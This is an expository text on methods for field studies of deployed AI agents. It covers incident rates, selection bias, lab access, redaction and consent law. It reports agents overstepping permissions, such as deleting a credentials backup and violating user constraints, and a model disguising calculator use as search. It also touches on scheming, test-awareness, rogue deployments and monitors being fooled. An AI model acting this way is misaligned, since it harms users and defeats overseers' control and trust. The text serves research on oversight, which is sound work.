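# Methods for observational field studies of deployed AI agents

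## What it means to study AI agents at work

An observational field study of AI agents records what agents do in organisations that already use them for real work. The organisation, not the researcher, decides which agent gets which task, permission or supervisor. It makes those decisions for its own reasons, and it usually owns the records as well. Epidemiologists who study smoking are in a similar position. They cannot order people to smoke, so they compare smokers with non-smokers, and much of their skill lies in recognising how that comparison can mislead.

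An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Suppose a software company gives its programmers a coding agent, and one of them asks it to tidy up a project folder. The agent lists the files, opens two, deletes a third and writes a short report. Each of those actions is a tool call. The whole sequence from request to report is a run, and its stored record is a transcript. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions that programmers agreed to share, held about 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user prompts in September 2026, or nearly nine calls per prompt.

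The deployment is the agent as this company has set it up, for example with access to some code repositories, an instruction to leave the customer database alone, and a rule that a programmer must approve changes before they go live. The software company is the deployer, and the provider is the company that developed the model and serves it to others.

The tidying job can go wrong even when the agent completes it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to clean up a folder of five files: two project files, two rubbish files, and an old backup with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three agents deleted the backup. They would have passed a test of ability, since the rubbish was gone. In a field study, the deletion would be an incident, meaning an event that meets the study's written definition of harmful or unauthorised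 behaviour.

Much of the best-documented evidence about such behaviour comes from AI laboratories, often from training or testing, rather than from ordinary customers like the software company. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists 44 cases. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports it issues with its models), 3 from an OpenAI post, and 2 from companies that took part in METR's assessment of early 2026. The participants in that assessment were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. So no company that only buys agents supplied any of the 44 cases. METR believes that most of the published cases happened in real use, but the developers chose which cases to publish.

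Other reports have similar origins. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* is about agents that exceeded their instructions during tests at the UK AI Security Institute. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its own staff's coding agents over five months, which produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from internal attack exercises. The imbalance is mostly due to privacy. OpenAI has acknowledged that the most informative evidence often depends on data that only the laboratories hold.

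### Laboratory, field experiment, observation

In a laboratory evaluation, the researcher writes the task and builds the environment. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials on 500 invented scenarios, which let them change one thing at a time. When they removed only the paragraph of the prompt that stated what the user had consented to, the share of Claude Code's runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Company logs would rarely allow such a clean comparison, because real requests seldom differ by a single paragraph.

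A field experiment takes place in real work and randomly assigns participants to different conditions. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one from Alibaba's customer service in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled routine chats, while 345 others continued to answer every chat themselves. Chats became shorter, about as many customers came back with the same problem, and ratings fell substantially on the chats that the agent was eligible to handle. Because assignment was random, the researchers can attribute these differences to the agent. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar trial on 100 shopping sites, which randomly assigned visitors to an AI sales agent or none. Companies have their own reasons to run experiments on ratings and sales, but few would remove supervision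 from a random half of their agents to find out what damage results.

The remaining method is observation. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories and searched them for moments when a programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118 such episodes. In 38% of them the agent had violated an explicit constraint. About nine out of ten episodes resulted only in wasted effort and lost trust, while eleven involved damage that was hard to reverse. Because the sessions were real work rather than staged tests, the researchers had no control over the conditions. Constraint violations made up 49% of episodes on the command line and 32% in code editors, but the two groups of programmers also used different agents for different tasks, and Tang and colleagues warn against attributing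 the gap to the command line.

### Why laboratory results do not settle field behaviour

Every scenario behind the 17.1% contains a trap, and most real folders do not, so the figure does not estimate how often Claude Code oversteps in a real company. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, went further and steered their trials towards the scenarios that most often produced a failure. Of 10,000 runs, 19.5% contained an unauthorised action. This method finds failures efficiently, but a company can learn almost nothing from it about how often to expect them. Research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want, has the same gap. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, list the lack of real-world prevalence estimates among the main limits of experiments. Even neutral benchmarks use tasks that their designers picked, as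 *AgentLogs* (2026) points out. It presents logs of 363,624 tasks that developers themselves gave to agents.

Laboratory tests may not reliably show even whether a misbehaviour is becoming more or less common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI to study 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by at least half between models. Test prompts chosen because they had provoked bad behaviour before predicted the direction of change in 7 of the 13 cases, about what chance would give. Replaying ordinary past conversations with the new model predicted it in 12. The sample is small, and the data left out business customers and coding agents.

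Replay also badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the real figure was 35.2. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. This is a problem for replaying agents, which depend on tools far more than chatbots do, although OpenAI has had some success in simulating the tools as well.

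Models may also recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as tests almost every time, but classified real traffic as tests only 5.4% of the time.

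A model that recognises a test might behave better because of it, or it might behave worse because nothing in a simulation has consequences. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, and they leave open whether models act on this unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also treats these as separate questions. It mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment, because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Recognition is therefore a reason to distrust a laboratory result, but it doesn't show whether the result overstates or understates how well the model behaves.

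An agent's behavior also depends on what surrounds the model. Anthropic describes an agent's autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and laboratory studies support the part about the product. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which coding product it ran inside. *SNARE* attributes 56% of the variation in its rates to the product, 21% to the model and the rest to particular pairings. But the two benchmarks conflict on which product is safest, apparently because their scenarios and scoring rules differed. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had the lowest rates in the first (0.2% to 4.5%) and, paired with the model GLM-5, the highest rate in the second (57.2%). Neither benchmark included real users, yet in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 91% of the visibly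 resolved problems were resolved by the agent after the programmer pushed back.

### Rates, chance and bias in an imagined study

In an imagined study of twenty companies, the companies' agents complete one million runs a month, and 100 of those runs contain an unauthorised action. That is the true count, which the researchers don't yet know.

The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by a denominator, the number of runs, agents or deployments in which an incident could have occurred. Here that is 100 / 1,000,000, or 10 per 100,000 runs. Other denominators give other figures for the same month. If a run averages 50 tool calls and each of the 100 runs with an incident contains one bad call, the rate is one in 500,000 calls. If those 100 runs all belong to eight of the 20 companies, 40% of companies had an incident. The choice of denominator also affects comparisons. Tang and colleagues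 found 0.132 episodes per user turn in code editors and 0.051 on the command line, so the rate in editors was more than two and a half times as high. But command-line sessions are longer, and the study's published shares imply roughly 0.85 episodes per session in editors and 0.68 on the command line, which makes the rate in editors only about a quarter higher.

Chance error is the variation that remains even when nothing has changed. For rare, independent events, the typical fluctuation is about the square root of the expected count. If 100 incidents are expected each month, the typical fluctuation is 10, and about 95% of months would fall within twice that, between 80 and 120 incidents. Chance error is proportionally much larger in small samples. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, researchers who read 10,000 randomly chosen runs should expect one incident, but the probability that they find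 none is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. Finding none would not show that the agents are safe. As a rule of thumb, zero incidents in *n* runs is still compatible with a rate of up to 3/*n*, which here is three times the true rate.

Real incidents are not independent, though. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a problem, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without a problem. When incidents cluster like this, a million runs provide less information than a million independent runs would, so the range of 80 to 120 is too narrow.

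Bias is error that more data does not remove. If the companies with the weakest supervision decline to take part, the study will understate the rate however long it runs. This is selection bias, a systematic difference between the cases a study includes and the cases it is meant to describe. *AgentLogs* criticizes *SWE-chat* for a version of this bias, because contributors must install a logging tool and commit its records along with their code, which skews the sample towards sessions that went well.

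Internal validity is the degree to which a conclusion is correct for the cases studied, and external validity is the degree to which it applies to other cases. The Alibaba experiment has high internal validity. Its external validity is more limited because the workers were remote freelancers paid per chat, and the agent was eligible for less than a tenth of all chats. Tang and colleagues cover many more kinds of work, but mainly in public projects, so work inside ordinary companies remains underrepresented.

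### Four claims a field study can make

The weakest claim a study can make is that a behaviour occurs. One of the 100 runs is enough to support it, provided the transcript shows the action, the agent lacked permission for it, and the setting was real. The last condition can be hard to verify, because Anthropic could not always tell whether a risky action in its customers' traffic was genuine or part of a customer's test. Researchers don't need the total number of runs to show that a behaviour occurs, but they do need it to estimate a rate, however many cases they find.

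To say how often the behaviour occurs, the researchers need the total of a million runs as well as the 100 incidents. They also need companies and runs that fairly represent the population they are studying, and a detection method with measured rates of missed incidents and false alarms.

A causal claim requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If 70 of the 100 incidents come from companies that let agents act without approval, the lack of approval may be the cause, or those companies may give their agents riskier jobs. Job risk would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both sides of the comparison. Random assignment deals with confounders; without it, researchers have to argue that nothing else explains the difference. Researchers can gather causal evidence without first having a field rate. The experiment with the consent paragraph is good evidence of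 a cause within its scenarios, but it does not measure frequency in any company.

To tell whether a behaviour is becoming more common, researchers need to measure it at two or more points in time, using the same definition, the same detection method and comparable companies. If the twenty companies have 150 incidents in two million runs six months later, the count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 10 to 7.5 per 100,000 runs. A rising share can also be misleading. Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of problems per user turn fell while constraint violations grew as a share of all problems. Because the overall rate fell, constraint violations could have become more frequent, become less frequent or stayed the same, so their rising share alone does not show that agents break rules more often than they used to.

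## How researchers get access to agents inside companies

The researchers in the imagined study could count a million runs because twenty companies gave them access. Real researchers usually have to choose between public records, which anyone can read but which cover little ordinary company work, and company records, which the companies can refuse to share, withdraw or edit. There are six main routes to data, and those that show the most about a deployment tend to give someone else the most control over what researchers publish.

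### Public traces and surveys

Public traces are records that programmers and their agents leave in the open, such as the coding sessions in *SWE-chat* or those that Tang and colleagues collected. Researchers can read whole transcripts, show them to critics and publish without anyone's approval. But they see almost nothing of what companies keep private, including internal code, customer data and the permissions an agent holds. They also rarely learn what happened after the session. A transcript may show that an agent deleted a backup but not whether anyone had another copy.

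Surveys reach more companies, and respondents can describe things that logs don't contain, such as whether a colleague checks the agent's work before it goes out. But people can only report what they noticed, so surveys miss incidents that nobody caught. Respondents' estimates may also be poor. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which drew on a survey of staff about their use of models, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

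When a company surveys its own staff, it decides what to publish and outsiders may see only a summary, whereas researchers who recruit their own respondents make that decision themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

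### Provider usage data and its blind spots

A provider serves many companies, so it can compare deployments across them, which no single customer could do. For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers' own software uses to access the model. It also studied Claude Code, its coding agent, where it could follow a run from start to finish. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. The provider alone decides whether to publish such results, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

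On the public API, Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into runs. Suppose one of the software company's agents reads a file of credentials, and a second agent that it called for help emails an outside address. Each step may look ordinary by itself. The provider can read whatever history the customer's software includes with each request, but it may be unable to tell that the two requests belong to the same job. It also cannot tell whether ten bad tool calls came from ten runs or one, so it cannot calculate a rate per run.

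Anthropic also cannot fully observe human review. It used a Claude model to estimate that 73% of tool calls had a human involved in some way, and treats this figure as an upper bound because the model sometimes detected a human where there was none. However, a customer's staff may check the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot observe, so the true share could be higher or lower than 73%.

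Anthropic also excluded groups of similar actions that involved too few tool calls or customers. This protects privacy, but an unusual failure at two or three companies would not appear in the results, and safety researchers are often looking for unusual failures.

Some companies' runs never enter model providers' data. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer certain business customers zero data retention, under which the provider generally does not store prompts and responses. Other customers rent models through a cloud company such as Amazon, which has stated in its documentation for Bedrock, its model rental service, that the models' developers cannot see customers' prompts or the responses. A company that runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, on its own machines need not send the developer anything. Banks, hospitals and government agencies have more reason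 than most to choose these arrangements, so provider data probably underrepresents work in which a mistake would be especially harmful.

### The deployer's own logs

The deployer can fill many of these gaps because it knows what the agent was allowed to do, who approved its actions and whether the deleted file mattered. With the deployer's records, researchers in the Alibaba experiment could connect each chat to the worker who supervised it, the customer's rating and any return visit about the same problem. A provider could not have made these connections from the requests to its model alone.

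The deployer's logs are incomplete too. They contain only what someone set the system to record, and they leave out agents that employees use through personal accounts. They may also lack the model's written reasoning, because some providers return only a summary of it. One company's logs are weak evidence about other companies.

Researchers usually get a company's agent logs under a contract that determines who can stop publication. If the company has to approve the manuscript, it can block any result it dislikes. A narrower clause lets the company check for confidential information within a fixed period and allows the researchers to disclose that they removed something. Both sides need to agree on these terms before the researchers see the data, because afterwards the company knows which results it would be allowing them to publish.

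### Work on the premises

Researchers who work inside a company can ask staff about what they find and request records they did not know existed when they wrote the contract. According to The Decoder, METR says outsiders investigating an incident need, among other things, the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts or environments, and interviews with staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

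In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four outside groups, introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Much of the work also concerns training and testing rather than agents in use. For example, Transluce, one of the four groups, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment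 evaluations, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme, has the part closest to a field study. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its plan to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. One of its questions is whether models try to subvert controls during internal use. Under the publication terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that.

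These terms are fairly good on publication, but assessors may still have little to publish. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not reach a finding. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). This delay is sensible for security flaws, but readers may learn about a system only after it has changed.

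### Research by an employee

Employees of the deployer or provider can often see the most. They can look up an unfamiliar project name, ask a colleague whether an alarming command was a test, and follow the same agents for months. Anthropic's staff wrote its autonomy study, which included figures on the company's own use of Claude Code that an outsider would have struggled to get. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

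The employer can normally stop publication, and readers seldom learn about the studies it stopped. Employers sometimes publish unflattering results. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in its replay study that its prediction for one misbehaviour was about twenty times too low. But readers cannot tell from a few candid papers how many less convenient ones a company withheld.

### METR's pilot with four companies

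METR's Frontier Risk Report combined several of these routes. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, so each company was both provider and deployer. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how quickly they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. Some companies reported incidents privately as well (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

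METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. After that, METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval.

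The companies still had two ways to limit what the public learned. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. A company could also redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without notice to readers.

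METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies affected its work. Because it depends on their cooperation, it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but does not describe the pilot as robust accountability.

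### How silent exit changes the result

Suppose ten companies join a study and each company's agents complete the same number of runs. The first company has 1 incident per 10,000 runs, the second has 2, and so on up to 10, so the true mean is 5.5. The three companies with the highest rates withdraw after seeing their private results. The published mean for the other seven is 4, which is 27% too low even though every number in the report is correct.

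The effect of exits on the published mean depends on which companies leave. If three companies left for reasons unrelated to their incident rates, the mean would still be 5.5 on average. But a company that has just read a bad report about itself has an obvious reason to leave, and leaving silently does it little harm.

The same exits can create a false trend. If all ten companies stay the following year and their agents behave as before, the published mean still rises from 4 to 5.5, or by more than a third. The exits can also distort a causal comparison. Suppose that the five companies with the lowest rates require human approval for risky actions and the other five do not. The two groups' true means are 3 and 8, a difference of 5. Without the three worst companies, the second group's mean is 6.5 and the difference shrinks to 3.5, so approval looks less useful than it would in the full data.

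The claim that incidents occur still holds, because the remaining seven companies have plenty of them. METR did not publish an average incident rate for its pilot, but the same reasoning applies to the pilot's conclusions. METR found that internal agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, and the companies that stayed are enough to support that finding. It also found that agents could not make such deployments highly robust. This second finding is reassuring about the companies in the report, but it might not hold for a company that left. METR did not state in its summary whether any company left.

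Researchers would help readers a great deal by disclosing how many companies left, even without naming them. Readers who knew that three of ten had left could test different assumptions about the missing rates. If those rates were anywhere from 0 to 20 per 10,000 runs, the true mean would lie between 2.8 and 8.8. That range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than reporting only the 4. Epidemiologists already do something similar under STROBE, their standard checklist for observational studies, by stating how many participants dropped out at each stage and why.

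### The assessment that lost most of its best evidence

Redaction affects which evidence appears in a study, much as silent exit affects which companies do. The clearest case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but a study of incidents could easily face the same terms.

A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though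 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reported that the withheld material included key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

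These terms were better than the pilot's because readers know roughly what is missing, but they still cannot check the central estimate. METR found that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different estimate.

Withholding evidence can also mislead readers in either direction. Here, someone who sees only the published evidence may find the case for acceleration weaker than METR does. In a study of incidents, redaction could make a company look safer than it is. The transcript of a serious failure may reveal a lot about internal systems, which gives the company a legitimate reason to withhold the cases that matter most.

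The same access allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

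### Is voluntary access worth having?

METR argues mainly that access lets it answer questions that outsiders otherwise could not. It says its access in the four-company pilot let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. One of its researchers also spent several weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled some of the software that monitors agents, which is hard to test from outside. The terms of access can also improve with each round. Anthropic says one reason to share evidence with evaluators and not with everyone is that some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

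SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from the companies for its work, but it accepts free tokens, the units of model use that they sell. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot opt out of regulation.

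Funding can ease some of these problems by paying for more staff and reducing the need for free tokens. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Conflicts of interest can be disclosed and managed to some extent. In the November assessment, one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But funding does not give METR a right to keep working inside companies, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

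Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors normally check claims against settled standards, but the study of whether humans could lose control of AI has few. Experts do not yet agree on how to interpret the evidence, so a verdict without the evidence gives other researchers little to test or improve, even if the evaluator is fully independent.

Voluntary access is a weak check on a company that wants to hide something, as critics say. Researchers can still learn a lot from it, particularly about whether a behaviour occurs at all. It is much less useful for estimating rates and trends, because missing companies and cases can skew the estimates.

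### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mainly require companies to report to public authorities. Neither law gives outside researchers a right to read the logs of agents inside companies.

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate such a model. These experts would get access without the provider's invitation, but they would work for the regulator and could not choose their own questions.

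Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to monitor performance after sale and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Deployers will also have to monitor the systems, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs would be valuable to researchers. However, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

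Even then, many incidents that interest safety researchers would go unreported. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, and deleting a backup would rarely do enough damage to qualify.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office summaries of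 their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects employees responsible for assessing such risks from retaliation if they report certain serious dangers, but it does not give them a general right to publish their employer's data.

The public will see little of this material directly, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Researchers could get a count of incidents from the summary, but they could not calculate a rate, because the law does not require developers to report the number of runs.

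The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, but it applies to a different industry, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want internal data to study risks to European society apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform can ask for changes on grounds such as security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The detailed rules have applied since October 29, 2025.

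Under such a system, a company with bad results could not withdraw, though it might still resist. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The system would also be harder to apply to agents. A platform holds most of the relevant records itself, whereas the record of an agent's run may be divided between the provider, a cloud company and the deployer. A right to the provider's data alone would leave researchers with the same gaps the provider has, including the human review it cannot see and the requests it cannot link.

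## Whose consent is needed, and what privacy protection hides

A company that opens all its logs to researchers can consent only for itself. Suppose a support worker at the company asks an agent to settle a complaint about a late delivery. The agent reads the customer's account, searches a colleague's email for the refund policy and writes to a courier firm, where a clerk replies. The transcript exposes the company's internal rules and any mistakes its agent made. It also contains the support worker's instructions, the colleague's private email, the customer's address and replies from the clerk, who may not know that an agent was writing.

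Of these five parties, only the company has signed anything. Researchers could ask the other four for consent, but if each agreed independently with a probability of 80%, all four would agree for only 41% of such runs (0.8^4). Researchers could keep 80% of the runs that involve only the employee. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore bias the study towards runs that involve few people, even though an agent that writes to many people has more chances to harm them.

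### Can an employee refuse?

A company can waive protection of its own trade secrets, but it cannot consent for its staff. Asking staff through their employer is also a problem, because a support worker who gets a consent form from a manager may worry that refusing will look like hiding something. The worker may also have a real mistake to hide, such as approving the deletion of a backup without reading what the agent proposed.

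The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warned in 2020 that consent given to an employer is unlikely to be freely given. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation, advises researchers not to rely on consent if they have any doubt that people can refuse. Its examples include prisoners, pupils and unemployed people.

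Researchers can make refusal safer by collecting the consent forms themselves, keeping the names of refusers from managers, and promising not to report results about individuals. In a team of three, though, a manager who notices that a third of the runs are missing can probably guess who refused.

### What the rules require

US research ethics is based on the Belmont Report of 1979, which was written after the exposure of the Tuskegee study. In that study, government doctors observed about 400 Black men with syphilis over forty years, deceived them about their illness and withheld treatment. The Belmont Report has three principles: respect for persons, which normally requires informed consent; beneficence, which means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits; and justice in who bears the burdens of research. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published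 in 2012, applied these principles to computer research and added respect for law and the public interest. It also recommends that researchers consider everyone their work might harm, including people they never deal with directly, such as the courier's clerk.

The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, lets an ethics board waive consent if a study meets five conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, and it must be impractical to carry out without the waiver. If it uses identifiable data, it must also be impractical to carry out without the identifiers. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers must inform participants afterwards where appropriate.

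The risk condition is probably the hardest to meet for a study of agent logs. Minimal risk means roughly the risks of everyday life, and an employee could lose a job over a transcript. An ethics board would want to know who could see names and whether anything could get back to the employer. Impracticability is easier to argue, though inconvenience alone is a weak reason. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, a systematic review, found that some authors count selection bias as impracticality. But the Common Rule mainly binds research with federal funding, so a company or a privately funded non-profit may have no ethics board to satisfy.

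The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also covers private research, and it does not always require consent. A private research group can often rely on its legitimate interest in the study, which it must weigh against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people in the data. A public university would more often rely on a task in the public interest that has a basis in law. If the customer's complaint mentions an illness, the researchers need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a specific national law. An ethics board may still want people to consent to taking part, even when the researchers have another legal basis for using their data.

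The EDPB gives research considerable weight in this balancing and presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose. These advantages apply only to genuine research, and the EDPB treats freedom to publish as one sign of it. A contract that lets the company veto the paper could therefore weaken the study's legal position as well as its credibility.

Researchers who receive data from a company must normally make sure that the people it concerns know the researchers have it. Exceptions apply, for instance, when telling each person would take disproportionate effort or seriously damage the research, but even then the researchers should usually publish a general notice. They would find it hard to claim disproportionate effort for someone an agent has just emailed, since the company has the address.

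The EU's AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The 2026 amendment postponed this duty to December 2027. It will not apply to most coding agents, and it covers use of the system rather than later research on its logs.

German works councils, which employees elect, have a stronger right. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and if they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Logging who asked an agent for what, and when, will usually require this agreement. In January 2024 Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's objection to staff using ChatGPT, partly because they used private accounts whose records the employer could not see. That reason would no longer apply if the employer collected such records for researchers.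 Even if a works council agrees on behalf of the workforce, an individual employee may still object.

### How people who consent differ from the rest

Requiring consent can bias a study of medical records. In *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026) used a consent waiver to read the records of 2,202 men who had a first prostate biopsy at a US veterans' hospital. The hospital had also asked these men to join a separate study that involved giving blood, and 56% had agreed in writing. Biopsies found cancer in 58% of the men who agreed, 69% of those who did not, and 63% of all the men. A study limited to the men who agreed would therefore have underestimated the cancer rate by about five percentage points.

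After adjusting for age, race and clinical measurements, Zheng and colleagues estimated that consenters had 0.41 times the odds of cancer that the others had. This combined figure is unexpectedly lower than their separate estimates for Black patients (0.78) and non-Black patients (0.53), so the raw percentages are a safer guide. Some men may also have objected to the blood sample rather than to anyone reading their records.

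In Geneva the bias was partly in the opposite direction. *REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) studied 44,819 hospital patients who had received a consent form by post. Of these, 23% signed it, 6% refused and 64% did not reply. Those who signed were more likely than those who did not reply to have cancer (7.6% against 4.2%) and to be Swiss (64% against 48%), but less likely to have a drug problem (1.5% against 2.0%). The hospital's data protection policy kept the researchers from analysing the patients who refused. This is a common problem, because refusal also removes the data that would show how refusers differ.

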